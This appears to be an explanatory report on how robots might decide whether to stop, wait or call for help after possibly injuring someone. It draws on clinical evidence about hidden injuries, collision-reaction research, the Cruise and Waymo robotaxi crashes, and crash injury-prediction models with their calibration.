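# Precautionary rules and expected-harm rules for a robot that cannot tell whether a person is injured

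## Hidden injuries and the robot's choice

Robots that lift, guide, deliver or drive work close enough to people to hurt them, and sometimes a robot is the only thing nearby when a person gets hurt. After a fall, a blow or a hard grip, the robot must decide whether to stop, move away, ask the person how they feel, keep watching or escalate. Escalating means passing the case to a human who can assess or treat the person, such as a remote operator, a nurse or an ambulance crew. The choice is easy when someone lies bleeding on the floor, but much harder when the injury is hidden. A hidden injury is physical damage that gives no reliable outward sign when the robot must decide.

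Robotics has mostly been able to avoid this question. Kojima, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey on Physical Risk Control* that an emergency stop resolves an incident in a closed factory but not in a home or a café, where people and the robot continue to share the space afterwards. They add that earlier surveys of robots run by large pretrained AI models generally left out what the robot does after an incident. Medicine has much longer experience with people who look fine but are not.

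### Why a badly hurt person can look well

An onlooker mostly sees the consequences of an injury, which take time to appear. A torn blood vessel shows no sign until enough blood has escaped or enough pressure has built up, and a cracked bone may hold until it shifts.

Age can lengthen the delay before symptoms appear. In *Cranial CT is a mandatory tool to exclude asymptomatic cerebral hemorrhage*, Schindler, Best and colleagues (2023) reviewed 227 people aged 65 or over who had fallen from standing height and had a head scan because they took anti-clotting drugs. Seventeen had bleeding inside the skull, and eight of them had no symptoms. The proposed explanation is that an older brain has lost mass, which leaves room for blood to collect before the pressure rises.

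Epidural haematoma is the standard example of a hidden injury. Blood collects between the skull and the dura, the membrane that lines it. According to *Traumatic brain injury*, a German review from 2023, more than 80% of these bleeds come from the middle meningeal artery or its branches. As pressure in the skull rises, the pupils widen and stop reacting, and breathing can fail. Some patients are stunned or knocked out, then have a lucid interval in which they wake, talk and walk about before they collapse. Patients usually deteriorate within 12 hours, according to *Coma and cerebral imaging* (2015).

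Sources disagree about how often the interval occurs. *Cerebral Surgery* (1895) reports it in 14 of 27 cases, the German review calls it rare, and a 2024 series from Nepal, *Clinico-radiological correlation with outcome in acute epidural haematoma*, found it in no patients. The disagreement probably matters less to a robot than it seems to, because only 44.9% of the Nepalese patients presented with loss of consciousness, so many people with an epidural bleed may be awake whether or not anyone records an interval. *Prognostic factors for early functional outcome in patients with epidural hematoma* (2026) warns that a good first score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, the standard 3-to-15 scale of consciousness, can be falsely reassuring before a rapid decline.

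Slow bleeding from the spleen can take far longer to show. Blood collects under the organ's capsule or inside its tissue, and the person's circulation stays stable while the blood is contained there. *Delayed Spleen Rupture After Trauma* (Ahmed, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) defines delayed rupture as bleeding more than 48 hours after a blunt blow in a patient who was stable at first. It can happen weeks later, and nobody is sure why. *Delayed Splenic Rupture Resulting in Massive Intraperitoneal Hemorrhage Post Ambulatory-Related Injury* (2018) describes one proposed cause, a pseudoaneurysm (a pocket of blood beside a damaged artery) whose wall degrades as the clot dissolves. *Trivial trauma and delayed rupture of a normal spleen* (2011) reports that up to 15% of patients with a damaged spleen present late, and that nearly 15% of patients with delayed rupture die, compared with about 1% of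 those with acute rupture. The patient in that report was 27 and had no risk factors.

**Compartment syndrome** is a possible hidden injury after a hard grip or a trapped limb. Muscles lie in sleeves of fascia, a tissue that barely stretches, so bleeding or swelling inside a sleeve raises the pressure and backs up blood in the veins. Cells deprived of blood die and release their contents, which draws in more fluid, until the small arteries close. *A rare cause of acute compartment syndrome in the thigh* (2020) describes this cycle. Muscle can start to die within two hours, and irreversible damage is common after six to eight, according to *Late‐Onset Development of Compartment Syndrome Following Penetrating Extremity Trauma With Vascular Injury* (2026). The main early sign is pain out of proportion to the injury. According to *Acute Compartment Syndrome in Orthopedics* (2015), it is too late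 for a good outcome by the time the pulse in the limb has gone, and the pain may fade as the nerves die. A person who stops complaining may therefore have got worse.

A person with a hip fracture may still be able to put weight on the leg, though with pain, if the broken ends stay in line. The pain usually starts at once, but it can be mistaken for something else. In *Occult proximal femoral fracture with radiating leg pain masquerading as sciatica* (2023), a 51-year-old man had leg pain for three months after falling off a bicycle before surgeons treated the break. Hospitals miss these fractures too. *The Necessity of CT Hip Scans* (2021) reports that up to 10% of hip fractures are not visible on the first X-rays, and *Occult fractures of the proximal femur* (2015) counted 82 such cases among 1,695 fractures at one trauma centre. If treatment is delayed, the bone can slip out of place.

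### What a robot's sensors would register

The table below is inference from the clinical signs. It does not come from trials of robots with injured people.

| Injury | Camera | Microphone | Force sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidural haematoma | Normal posture and gait at first; later drowsiness or collapse | Normal speech, perhaps a complaint of headache; later confusion or silence | The force of the blow, if the robot was part of the contact |
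| Bleeding spleen | Usually nothing early; later pallor or fainting | Perhaps a complaint of pain, sometimes far from the spleen | The force of the blow, if the robot was part of the contact |
| Compartment syndrome | Swelling, if the limb is bare | Pain that seems too strong for the injury | How hard and how long the robot gripped |
| Hip fracture, still standing | A limp, or reluctance to load one leg | Pain on standing or walking | Uneven weight on a supporting arm |

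A robot may not be able to measure reliably how tense a muscle is by pressing on the limb, since clinicians judge firmness unreliably by hand, according to *Acute Compartment Syndrome Following Repeated Calf Kicks in an Elite-Level Kickboxing Athlete* (2026). Measuring the tension directly takes a needle or a manometer, as *A Case of Recurrent Compartment Syndrome with Concomitant Use of Eliquis* (2022) describes.

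Existing sensor tests are not encouraging. *A Multi-Robot Platform for Robotic Triage Combining Onboard Sensing and Foundation Models* (Hughes, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) describes robots built for a mass-casualty competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, and tested on volunteers and manikins with simulated wounds. Reading the pulse from skin colour on video frequently failed when the robot had no clear view of skin. A neural network that estimated pulse tended to return 72 to 78 beats per minute whatever the true rate. This is a serious problem with hidden bleeding, because a rising pulse can be one of the few signs, and the network would have reported a normal rate. Radar did better on people who kept still. Three image classifiers judged severe bleeding correctly in 44% to 51% of cases, about what a coin toss would achieve on a yes-or-no question.

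Combining weak signals helps robots assess casualties. Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage*, fed their robots' readings into a Bayesian network, a model that links findings by probabilities, and raised the share of correct findings from 14% to 53% across 20 simulated casualties. But the findings covered only outward signs: bleeding, laboured breathing, wounds by body region, and alertness. The scoring sheet had no entry for pressure inside the skull or a torn organ under unbroken skin. Home robots have checked for similar signs. A prototype by Cooney, Pashami and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring interactive capabilities for home robots via medium fidelity prototyping*, checked a fallen person for blue hands, chin position, breathing sounds and visible blood. The robot dog of Meng, Sandoval and colleagues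 (2026), in *From Companion to Guardian*, ends its safety check when the person answers "okay". Someone in a lucid interval, when a person with a head injury seems well before getting worse, could pass both checks.

### Four outcomes, and how to count them

Whatever the robot does, the case ends in one of four ways. A set of real patients makes them concrete. Dubucs, Even and colleagues (2026), in *Risk stratification for significant acute traumatic intracranial hemorrhage in older adults*, followed 1,620 people aged 65 or over who hit their heads in a ground-level fall and had a scan at one of five European emergency departments. Seventy-two of them (4.4%) had significant bleeding inside the skull. Suppose a robot had escalated for everyone with a symptom, such as headache, vomiting or confusion, and for everyone whose symptoms nobody could assess. The study's counts then fall out like this:

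| | Robot escalates | Robot does not escalate |
|---|---|---|
| Injured | Timely help: 57 | Missed injury: 15 |
| Not injured | False alarm: 691 | Correctly left alone: 857 |

A missed injury is an injury that needed care but that the robot did not escalate in time. A call made seven hours into a compartment syndrome therefore counts as a missed injury and goes in the top right cell.

Sensitivity is the share of injured people a test flags, here 57 of 72, or 79%. Specificity is the share of uninjured people it clears, here 857 of 1,548, or 55%. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for these two measures because a robot that never called for help would have been right about 96% of these patients while missing every bleed.

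Dubucs and colleagues then derived a stricter rule, under which a doctor orders a scan if the patient has any of eight findings, including a visible impact on the scalp or forehead. It flagged all 72 patients with bleeds and cleared 675 patients without one, for a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 44%. Compared with the symptom test, it caught 15 more bleeds and raised 182 more false alarms. The sensitivity may be too high, because the rule was tested on the same patients it was fitted to, all of whom doctors had already chosen to scan. A robot would also have less information, since these patients reached hospital a median of two hours after the fall and were examined by a doctor.

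Studies of injured people often classify them by the Injury Severity Score (ISS). Clinicians grade the worst injury in each of six body regions from 1 to 6, then add the squares of the three highest grades. The total runs from 0 to 75 (a single grade 6 sets it at 75), and a total above 15 usually counts as severe. A head bleed graded 4 with an arm bruise graded 1 scores 16 + 1 = 17, which is severe. A hip fracture graded 3 with no other injury scores 9, below the threshold for severe injury, although the patient may well need an operation. A robot never has this score when it must decide, because the grades come from the diagnosis.

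### Two families of rule

A precautionary rule requires protective action before anyone has confirmed harm, without weighing each case in full. The simplest version is stop-and-escalate, in which the robot stops its task and calls a human unless injury has been ruled out. Trauma services similarly accept overtriage (sending people with minor injuries to high-level care) to limit undertriage (failing to send people with severe injuries there). Radiation protection uses the principle of ALARA, "as low as reasonably achievable", under which people keep reducing a risk until further reduction would be unreasonable.

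Under an expected-harm rule, the robot chooses the action with the lowest expected harm, calculated by multiplying the harm of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. This includes harm from false alarms, such as a frightened patient, an unnecessary ambulance ride, or a nurse called away from someone else. The rule implies a call threshold, the probability of injury above which calling for help has lower expected harm than not calling.

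The two kinds of rule agree when an injury is likely and calling for help has little downside, but they disagree about what the robot may do when the probability is low and uncertain. An expected-harm rule lets the robot carry on if the probability is low enough. Defenders of precaution reply that the estimate is least reliable when the sensors register nothing, which is normal with a hidden injury. Defenders of expected-harm rules answer that calls for help also harm people, and that a rule that ignores probabilities can forbid every available action or keep the robot still while harm develops. An expected-harm rule would decide whether 15 extra bleeds found justify 182 extra false alarms by weighing the probabilities and harms in each case, whereas a precautionary rule largely settles the question in advance.

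### The running case

A care robot is helping a 78-year-old man to stand. The man, who takes a blood thinner, slips, and his head may have touched the bed frame, but something blocks the robot's view at that moment. Then he gets up.

We assume a 5% chance that he has an injury needing urgent care. This figure is illustrative, and a working robot would have to estimate its own from the event. It is close to the 4.4% with significant bleeding in the European cohort, and to the 8 bleeds that Schindler and colleagues found among 160 patients without symptoms. But both groups had reached a hospital with a known or suspected head injury, whereas his is only possible. The figure also depends on the definition of "urgent", since only 5 of the 1,620 needed urgent neurosurgery, while 10 died of their brain injury. On the other hand, his 5% also covers injuries to his hip and any other part of his body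 he may have landed on.

If he is bleeding inside the skull, it is more likely to be subdural (beneath the dura) than epidural. Dubucs and colleagues found subdural blood in 61 of their 72 patients and epidural blood in 4. This does not make the robot's job easier, because a subdural haematoma can appear at once or months after the blow.

The evidence for treating the blood thinner as the decisive fact is surprisingly weak. In the European cohort, 29 of 731 people on anticoagulants had significant bleeding (4.0%), compared with 43 of 889 who took none (4.8%). A German study from 2025, *The role of routine cranial CT imaging in geriatric head trauma*, also found no link between long-term anticoagulants and bleeding, though it cites other work in which antiplatelet drugs such as aspirin did raise the risk. Doctors may scan people on anticoagulants after lighter knocks, which would hide a real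 effect. The drug could still matter once a bleed has begun, because a haematoma can keep growing in someone whose blood clots poorly.

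## Stopping after contact, and when it does harm

The care robot has to do something with its arm and wheels well before anyone can examine the man. He may still be holding on to the robot, or it may be holding him. "Stop" can mean at least five different actions, and each can worsen some injury, even though stopping seems the obvious choice.

| Action | What the robot does | Hidden injury it could worsen |
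|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Its motors hold the arm where it was at contact | Compartment syndrome, if the arm has trapped a limb |
| Release force | Its motors carry only the arm's own weight, so a person can push the arm aside | A hip fracture whose ends are still in line, if the person was leaning on the arm |
| Back away | The arm or base retreats from the contact | A bleed inside the skull, if the retreat knocks the person over or hits them again |
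| Stay in place | A vehicle or wheeled base remains where it came to rest | Compartment syndrome, if a wheel is resting on a limb; any internal bleed, if traffic then hits the person |
| Move out of traffic | A vehicle drives to the kerb | A bleeding spleen, or a fracture that has not yet slipped, if the person is under the vehicle |

The last column is inference from how these injuries develop, not a finding from trials.

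### How a robot arm reacts to a collision

In *Safe Robot Reflexes*, Vorndamme, Melone and colleagues divide a collision into phases. In the first instant, the force depends largely on the arm's speed and moving mass, and no controller can react fast enough to reduce it. A slower push follows, which the controller can ease or continue. Most real injuries, and especially deaths, happen in this second phase, when the machine keeps crushing the person. Industry therefore adopted the rapid safety stop, which the authors describe as the only standardised reaction to a collision.

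Stopping works well if the body part that was hit can move away, but badly if, for example, a hand is caught between the robot arm and a table. When the arm freezes, its target becomes the joint position at the moment of contact, q*(t) = q(t_c), and the motors resist any push away from that position, including from someone trying to free their hand. Vorndamme and colleagues count pinning a body part against something fixed for more than half a second as clamping, and they warn of severe contusions. A care robot that froze around a forearm and waited for a technician could hold it for far longer, perhaps long enough to deprive the muscle of blood.

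Passive reactions lower the risk of clamping. In "zero-g" control, the motors supply only the torque that cancels gravity, so a trapped person can push the arm away. Active retraction moves the arm 5 or 9 cm away, depending on the version, but without information about what is behind it, the robot may hit someone. Vorndamme and colleagues also designed mixed reactions. In one, the arm stops for a tenth of a second, measures the direction of the greatest force and retreats along it. In two others, the arm yields until it has moved 2 cm and then stops, which should give the person room to get free without sending the arm into anything else.

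Care robots have an extra problem because people lean on them. Zero-g control offsets the arm's own weight but doesn't support a man using the arm to stand. Switching to it after contact would free his trapped wrist but could drop him on a cracked hip.

Vorndamme and colleagues want the robot to choose its reaction based on the task, what the arm is carrying, what it hit and whether that thing could move, the person's circumstances, and any dangerous objects nearby. Engineers test each candidate reaction in bench experiments that reproduce the worst case. A reaction counts as safe only if measured quantities, such as the lasting contact force and the distance the arm travels after contact, stay within limits throughout.

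Two features of this scheme make it a poor fit for hidden injury. First, it describes the person by whether they meant to touch the robot, whether they can move freely and how experienced they are, but not by whether they might be hurt. Second, after reacting to a collision, the arm waits for a recovery signal, which can be a push from the user or a timeout, then returns to the point of collision and resumes its task. The timeout would be the same whether the person had walked off unharmed or was lying dazed beside the bed.

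The scheme also depends on knowing the type of collision, either because the designers ruled out other types or because the software classifies the contact accurately. Vorndamme and colleagues concede that some situations will require perception beyond the state of the art.

The standardised stop is called a protective stop. *Collaborative Robotics* (Falco, Marvel and Norcross, 2012) describes the version in the standards then under development for robots that share space with people, in which the robot halts if the force or pressure of a contact exceeds the limit for that region of the body. ISO/TS 15066, the technical specification that followed in 2016, based its limits on research into when people begin to feel pain. Both documents predate the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, so they cannot be used to establish what that edition requires of a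 protective stop or whether it permits other reactions.

A protective stop of the kind Falco and colleagues describe responds to force on the robot, not to injury. If the man's head hit the bed frame but not the arm, the contact sensors may register nothing unusual and the arm may keep moving. A care robot would need another trigger, such as a sudden drop in the weight it is supporting.

Robots that move through public places raise the same questions, and they are heavier. *Physical Safety in Collisions Between Robots and Pedestrians* describes simulations of several ways Qolo, a robot that carries a person, could react after hitting a walking man or child. It also notes that safety requirements mostly cover a robot's users and often leave out passers-by. The best-documented real cases involve robotaxis.

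### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

According to the *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) from Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, the software in its cars responded to a collision by pulling over out of traffic in many cases and staying where it was in others, depending on who else was involved, where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. The software selected the wrong response after a collision in San Francisco on the night of 2 October 2023.

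Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs the crash from investigation reports that Cruise commissioned. A woman was crossing against the signal and had stopped in the lane next to the Cruise car's when a human-driven Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph. The blow threw her into the Cruise car's path. She entered its lane 0.78 seconds before it reached her, and braking at that moment would have avoided contact. The car braked later and hit her at 18.6 mph. Its left front wheel ran over her about a quarter of a second later, and the car stopped 1.78 seconds after it hit her, with her underneath.

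The car set off again a twentieth of a second later. Its collision detection system had recorded a side impact, partly because the car's own body blocked the lidar's view of the woman at close range, and the software responded by pulling over. A mapping error also contributed. The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Her legs resisted the motion and made a wheel spin, which put the software into a degraded mode that stopped the car. Otherwise it might have gone on for up to 100 feet. It came to rest 8.8 seconds after the impact, with a tyre on at least one of her legs. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view the whole time, but the software detected the legs only briefly and did not classify or track them.

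Exponent, an engineering firm, investigated the technical cause. It mainly found that the car misclassified the collision as a side impact and so pulled over instead of making an emergency stop, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident*. Exponent identified no hardware or software failure. The system did what its designers had built it to do after a side impact. Koopman notes that Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have known an impact had occurred and would not have driven on without investigating.

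The pullover was meant to reach a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman objects that the name overstates the condition's safety. It need not be the least risky option available, and SAE J3016, which defines the term, excludes safety from its scope. A car may well be safer at the kerb than in a live lane, but only if it can get there without hurting anyone, and driving there is dangerous when a person is underneath. Koopman argues that, at a minimum, the position of every vulnerable road user, including anyone who might be under the vehicle, must be unambiguous before it moves.

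Pulling over has a benefit, because a stopped robotaxi blocks traffic and can get in the way of emergency crews. Cruise had already been heavily criticized for both, and Koopman suspects that this criticism influenced the design. He agrees that clearing the lane is desirable, but thinks that after a collision, a brief wait for remote staff is worth the disruption.

An expected-harm rule would probably agree with him here, because wrongly guessing that no one was under the car could kill someone, while waiting a minute would have inconvenienced other drivers. Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur with this software once every 10 million to 100 million miles, but a rate per mile is the wrong number for this decision. The car had to choose just after hitting an obstacle that its software had already presumed might be a person, when the chance of someone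 being underneath was far higher than on an average mile.

Remote staff might have supplied the missing fact if the car had waited. They connected within five seconds of the impact, saw on slightly delayed video that the woman had been thrown onto the hood, heard the bumps, and found the car already pulling over. Koopman found no indication that they or anyone else at Cruise called the emergency services; a bystander did, about two minutes after the crash. Rescuers asked the remote staff to keep the car in place until they had freed her. Staying put was right by then, even with a tyre on her leg, because the rescuers, unlike the software, could see how she lay.

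Koopman concludes from this that remote operators should alert emergency services immediately if they have any reason to believe that an injury has occurred or might have. This strongly precautionary rule would also produce needless calls. His evidence is limited because investigators interviewed only available employees and contractors, and parts of the technical report are heavily redacted.

Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and said that an updated car would have remained stationary. The filing links the defect to a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground" in the car's path. That description may be too narrow, since the woman was at least partly on the hood before she went under the wheel. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the US road-safety regulator's investigation, counts five collisions between Cruise cars and pedestrians, three of them with injuries. Five cases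 are too few to show how often the software responded correctly. Cruise had ceased business operations by the time the investigation closed.

### The Waymo crash of 23 January 2026

In Santa Monica, California, a Waymo robotaxi hit a child and stopped in its lane almost immediately. The fullest official account is NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report from the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The empty car was travelling at 17 mph near a school when a nine-year-old girl came out quickly from between two stopped vehicles. It braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb. A remote assistance agent in Michigan called 911 and only later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until police arrived.

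The girl reported minor injuries and did not need medical transport, according to the NTSB. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened the regulator's investigation, also records minor injuries, citing Waymo. But police said first responders evaluated her with a parent present and did not report any injuries, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026).

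Accounts also differ on who called for help. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states "we called 911", which fits the NTSB account, while the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* credits witnesses with the call. Both may be true, since several people often call about the same crash. The disagreement about injury is harder to dismiss. If responders can record no injury in a child who reports minor ones, the lack of a recorded injury is weak evidence that a person is unhurt. The NTSB account also ends at the scene, so it does not rule out an injury that appeared later that day.

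No final finding has appeared. The NTSB account was still preliminary in September 2026 and gave no probable cause. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* mentions the NHTSA investigation but gives no outcome. NHTSA has said it will examine the car's response after the impact as well as its caution near the school.

The Santa Monica crash gives only limited support to Koopman's advice. The girl had walked to the kerb and was plainly not under the car, so an immediate pullover might have harmed nobody. The published account also leaves open whether Waymo's software would have kept the car stopped without the agent, which is the decision that went wrong at Cruise. The crash does show that a robotaxi company can stop the car in its lane, have a person call for help and move the car only when that person directs it. The agent called for help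 even though the girl had got up and walked away, which is right if an injury can be hidden.

### An order for the first seconds

The following sequence of steps is for a robot that has just touched someone or detected a fall. It combines evidence from robot arms and cars, but has not been tested as a protocol.

1. **Stop adding force.** The robot abandons its task and planned motion before it tries to classify what happened. A wrong classification matters less if the robot is no longer pushing.

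2. **Check whether the robot is pressing on the person or holding them up.** An arm that is pressing should yield a few centimetres and then halt. An arm that is bearing weight should hold still until the person has other support. Sometimes it will be doing both, for instance when a man leans on the arm that has pinned his wrist. It might then keep its height and yield sideways, much as one of the reactions that Vorndamme and colleagues designed lets an arm move freely while it keeps a container upright. That would need testing with people who actually lean on the arm.

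3. **Keep the wheels still until the robot has located everyone.** If it loses track of a person at the moment of contact, it should assume that they are under it or against it. The danger does not depend on a collision. The Los Angeles Times describes video of a cat that lingered under a stopped Waymo for several seconds, with a woman crouching beside the car to coax it out, before the car pulled away and crushed it.

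4. **Get a human's approval before moving the base or vehicle.** The exception is when staying would leave the person in immediate danger, such as a fire, and the robot can see that they are clear of its wheels. Without some exception, the rule would lead to paralysis, in which the robot keeps still while harm develops.

5. **Do not resume the task on a timer.** Silence is not a recovery signal. The robot should wait until it, or a human it has contacted, has decided what to do about a possible injury.

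The 78-year-old man is already standing again, so the robot should hold its arm still for him to use as a rail, keep its base in place until its cameras have located his feet, and pause helping him up. It can then estimate how hard his head hit the bed frame, if it hit the frame at all.

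## Estimating the chance of an injury from the event

The robot missed the moment when the man's head may have touched the bed frame. It still has measurements of the event, such as how far he dropped and how suddenly his weight came off its arm, and could use them to estimate the chance of an injury it cannot observe. Some cars already make similar estimates. After a crash, a car with advanced automatic collision notification (AACN) contacts an emergency centre, often through an operator such as General Motors' OnStar. It sends its location and an estimate of the chance that someone inside is severely injured, before anyone has examined them.

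### How a crash becomes a probability

Enriquez and Lee, in *Predicting Severe Injury in Motor Vehicle Crashes*, built a model of this kind for NHTSA using 13,146 vehicles from crashes that US investigators examined between 1999 and 2015. Every vehicle had changed speed by at least 15 mph or deployed an airbag, which is what usually triggers an AACN call. After they weighted the sample to represent crashes nationally, 2% of the vehicles had a front-row occupant with a severe or fatal injury.

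The model has five inputs. The most important is delta-v, the change in the vehicle's velocity during the impact, which can be small even at high speed if the car only scrapes a barrier. The others are the direction of the force, whether everyone wore a belt, whether there were several significant impacts, and the type of vehicle. Logistic regression adds these up into a score, s, and converts the score into a probability, p, between 0 and 1:

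p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

s = −14.47 + 3.51 × ln(delta-v in mph) + direction + vehicle type − 1.43 if everyone wore a belt + 0.54 if there were several impacts

The direction term is 0 for a hit from the rear, 1.06 from the front, 1.78 from the right and 2.68 from the left, where a US driver sits. The vehicle term is 0 for a car, −0.49 for a van, −0.53 for a pickup and −0.75 for an SUV. Each term multiplies the odds, p/(1 − p), by a fixed amount. Doubling delta-v multiplies them by about 11, and belts on everyone divide them by about four. Putting some crashes through the formula gives these estimates:

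| Crash | Estimated chance of a severe injury |
|---|---|
| Car, 25 mph delta-v, hit once from the front, everyone belted | 2.8% |
| Same crash, but in an SUV | 1.3% |
| Same crash, but with several impacts | 4.7% |
| Same crash, but someone unbelted | 10.7% |
| Same crash, but hit from the left | 12.7% |
| Same crash, but with a 50 mph delta-v | 24.6% |

Most real estimates are much lower, with a median of 0.6%.

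In *Second Generation AACN Injury Severity Prediction Algorithm*, Wang, Kohoyda-Inglis and colleagues replaced the four directions with a continuous angle and found that having an occupant aged 55 or over roughly triples the odds. The car cannot sense age, so an OnStar operator asks for it over the voice link. A care robot probably knows the man's age already.

### What an area under the curve of 0.843 means

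Enriquez and Lee report an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.843. If every vehicle that held a severely injured person is paired with every vehicle that did not, the AUC is the share of pairs in which the model gave the first vehicle the higher estimate. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. Enriquez and Lee calculated this by cross-validation, fitting the model on nine-tenths of the data and testing it on the remaining tenth, ten times over. They call the result excellent, following a textbook convention.

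An AUC can make a model look better than it is, though. Many of the pairs match a violent crash with a mild one, and almost any measure of violence would rank those correctly. A robot has the harder task of telling apart two people who took the same knock, only one of whom is bleeding. An AUC also doesn't show when to call. At the 20% cut-off that a US expert panel recommended, the same model identified only 26% of the vehicles with a severe injury.

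Tests on new crashes give mixed results. The AUC of the model in *Injury Severity Prediction Algorithm Based on Select Vehicle Category* (Ejima, Goto and colleagues, 2022) fell from 0.854 in cross-validation to 0.817 on separate data. The AUC of the model by Wang and colleagues rose from 0.872 on national data to 0.946 on 924 people in OnStar-equipped vehicles in Michigan, but only 11 of those people had severe injuries.

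Data on serious injuries were also scarce for Subaru's models. In *Validation of Vehicle-Based Injury Severity Prediction Using Crash Telemetry Data*, Ejima, Zhang and colleagues (2026) could match only 56 cases to medical records, and just one involved a serious injury. They then tested the models on national records of fatal crashes, and the models flagged 52% to 57% of the fatal cases. Leaving out crashes with multiple impacts raised this to between 63% and 74%, perhaps because the sensors cannot identify the direction of the force when a car is hit more than once. The Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco also got the direction of an impact wrong, and a model that received "side impact" as an input would have based its estimate on that error.

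Some injuries have causes that the model's inputs leave out. In *Field Assessment of GM/OnStar Occupant-Based Injury Severity Prediction*, Owen, Wang and Zhang examined the severe injuries that GM's models had missed. One driver, aged 60, had apparently had a medical emergency before the crash, and the model estimated the risk at 0.4%. Another was hit by an object that came through the windscreen, and the estimate was 0.5%. Similarly, a man at home might fall because he has fainted or had a stroke. A low estimate would show that his fall was gentle, but not that he is well.

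### The 2025 specification for crash models

In July 2025 the International Organization for Standardization published *Road vehicles* (ISO/TS 4654:2025), a technical specification for building and testing AACN models. It covers predictions for vehicle occupants and for vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. It has clauses on logistic regression, measures of accuracy, monitoring, and whether a model remains valid in other places and at later dates.

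ISO's March 2025 draft suggested inputs for models that estimate the chance of injury to people outside the vehicle, including the speed of the striking vehicle and where on the vehicle the person hit. But it also noted that no such model was known to be in service, because vehicles cannot yet detect these collisions reliably.

The specification includes no model of its own and no guidance on what to do with the probability. Stopping there is reasonable, because a 5% chance of severe injury might justify asking a nurse to look in but not sending a helicopter. But a robot maker could follow the whole document and still have no rule for when to escalate.

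### What a robot could use instead

Ambulance crews in the United States also have to judge people by what happened to them, and their criteria are a better starting point for a care robot than crash data such as delta-v and seat belt use. *National guideline for the field triage of injured patients* (Newgard, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) sets out the evidence behind the current version. The American College of Surgeons handout for crews lists a fall from more than 10 feet at any age. It also lists, as factors to consider, anticoagulant use and low falls with a significant head impact in people aged 65 or over. The man beside his bed would not qualify on fall height alone, but his age and the possible blow to his head bring him within the criteria.

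The table below lists what a robot might measure or look up. The weaknesses in the table are inferences, except for the evidence on blood thinners, which comes from the European patients described earlier.

| Input | Where the robot would get it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Contact force | Sensors in its joints or skin | Misses any blow from furniture or the floor |
| Fall height | Depth camera, or the arm's position when the weight came off | Leaves out what the person landed on |
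| Body part | Camera | Furniture, bedding or the robot's own arm can block the view |
| Age | Care record | A rough stand-in for frailty |
| Blood thinners | Care record | No clear link with bleeding among the European patients, and the record may be out of date |

Nobody has yet fitted coefficients to a list like this using robots' own incidents. A designer could set them by judgement, but should be careful with factors that only sound decisive. For example, a large coefficient for blood thinners would greatly raise the estimated chance that the man is injured, based on weak evidence. The robot could also use what he says about how he feels, but that has its own problems.

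### Why contact limits reveal little about internal bleeding

Contact force looks like the most promising input because ISO/TS 15066 already sets limits for it. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) describes that document as still the main technical guideline in the field. However, the limits may not reliably separate harmless contacts from injuries.

The limits cannot support either conclusion. The Association for Advancing Automation's *ISO/TS 15066 Explained* describes how researchers at the University of Mainz tested 100 people to find the force and pressure at which pain begins in 29 areas of the body. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* reports a study with the same endpoint, in which 112 volunteers took gradually increasing loads at 28 points on the body until they felt slight pain. The German accident insurers' body DGUV, which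 helped to develop the limits, explains in *Medical/biomechanical requirements* that designers work from either the pain threshold or the onset of injury, meaning swelling or a minor haematoma (a bruise, not blood collecting inside the skull).

Experiments like these have to stop long before the force could tear a volunteer's spleen, so they show what force a designer should stay under, but not how the chance of internal bleeding rises once a robot exceeds it. The volunteers may also not represent the people a care robot helps. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* measured 37 adults aged 19 to 32, whereas the man by the bed is 78.

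A contact can stay within every limit and still lead to a serious injury. A gentle push might make a frail person lose their balance and be injured in the fall. A robot therefore has good reason to raise its estimate of the chance of injury when the force exceeds the limit, but little reason to lower it when the force is below the limit.

### Calibration

A model can rank people well by risk and still give the wrong probabilities. If it halved every estimate, its AUC would not change, because the order would be the same. Calibration is how closely the estimates match the observed injury rates. When a well-calibrated robot estimates a 5% chance of injury, the person is injured about 5% of the time.

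Suppose a robot estimates a 5% chance of injury after each of 1,000 falls, which implies about 50 injuries. If doctors find only 20, the true rate is about 2%, and the robot has been calling for help based on a risk 2.5 times the true one. The simplest fix is to change the constant in the score, which multiplies all the odds by the same amount. Moving 5% to 2% means multiplying the odds by 0.39, so an estimate of 20% becomes about 9%. This works only if the model's relative risks are right. It also requires many falls, because with only 200, a gap between 10 expected injuries and 4 found could more easily be due to chance.

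GM's field results seem to show real miscalibration. Among the drivers whose hospital records Owen and colleagues could find, the model gave 63 a risk of severe injury of at least 20%. At least 13 of them should have had severe injuries, but only 6 did. Chance alone would produce so few at most about 2% of the time. (Owen and colleagues count a score of 15 or more as severe, which is the same as a score above 15 because no three squares add up to 15.) They judge the model's performance to be strong, and it did separate high-risk from low-risk drivers fairly well, but a rule that multiplies harms by probabilities also needs those probabilities to be accurate.

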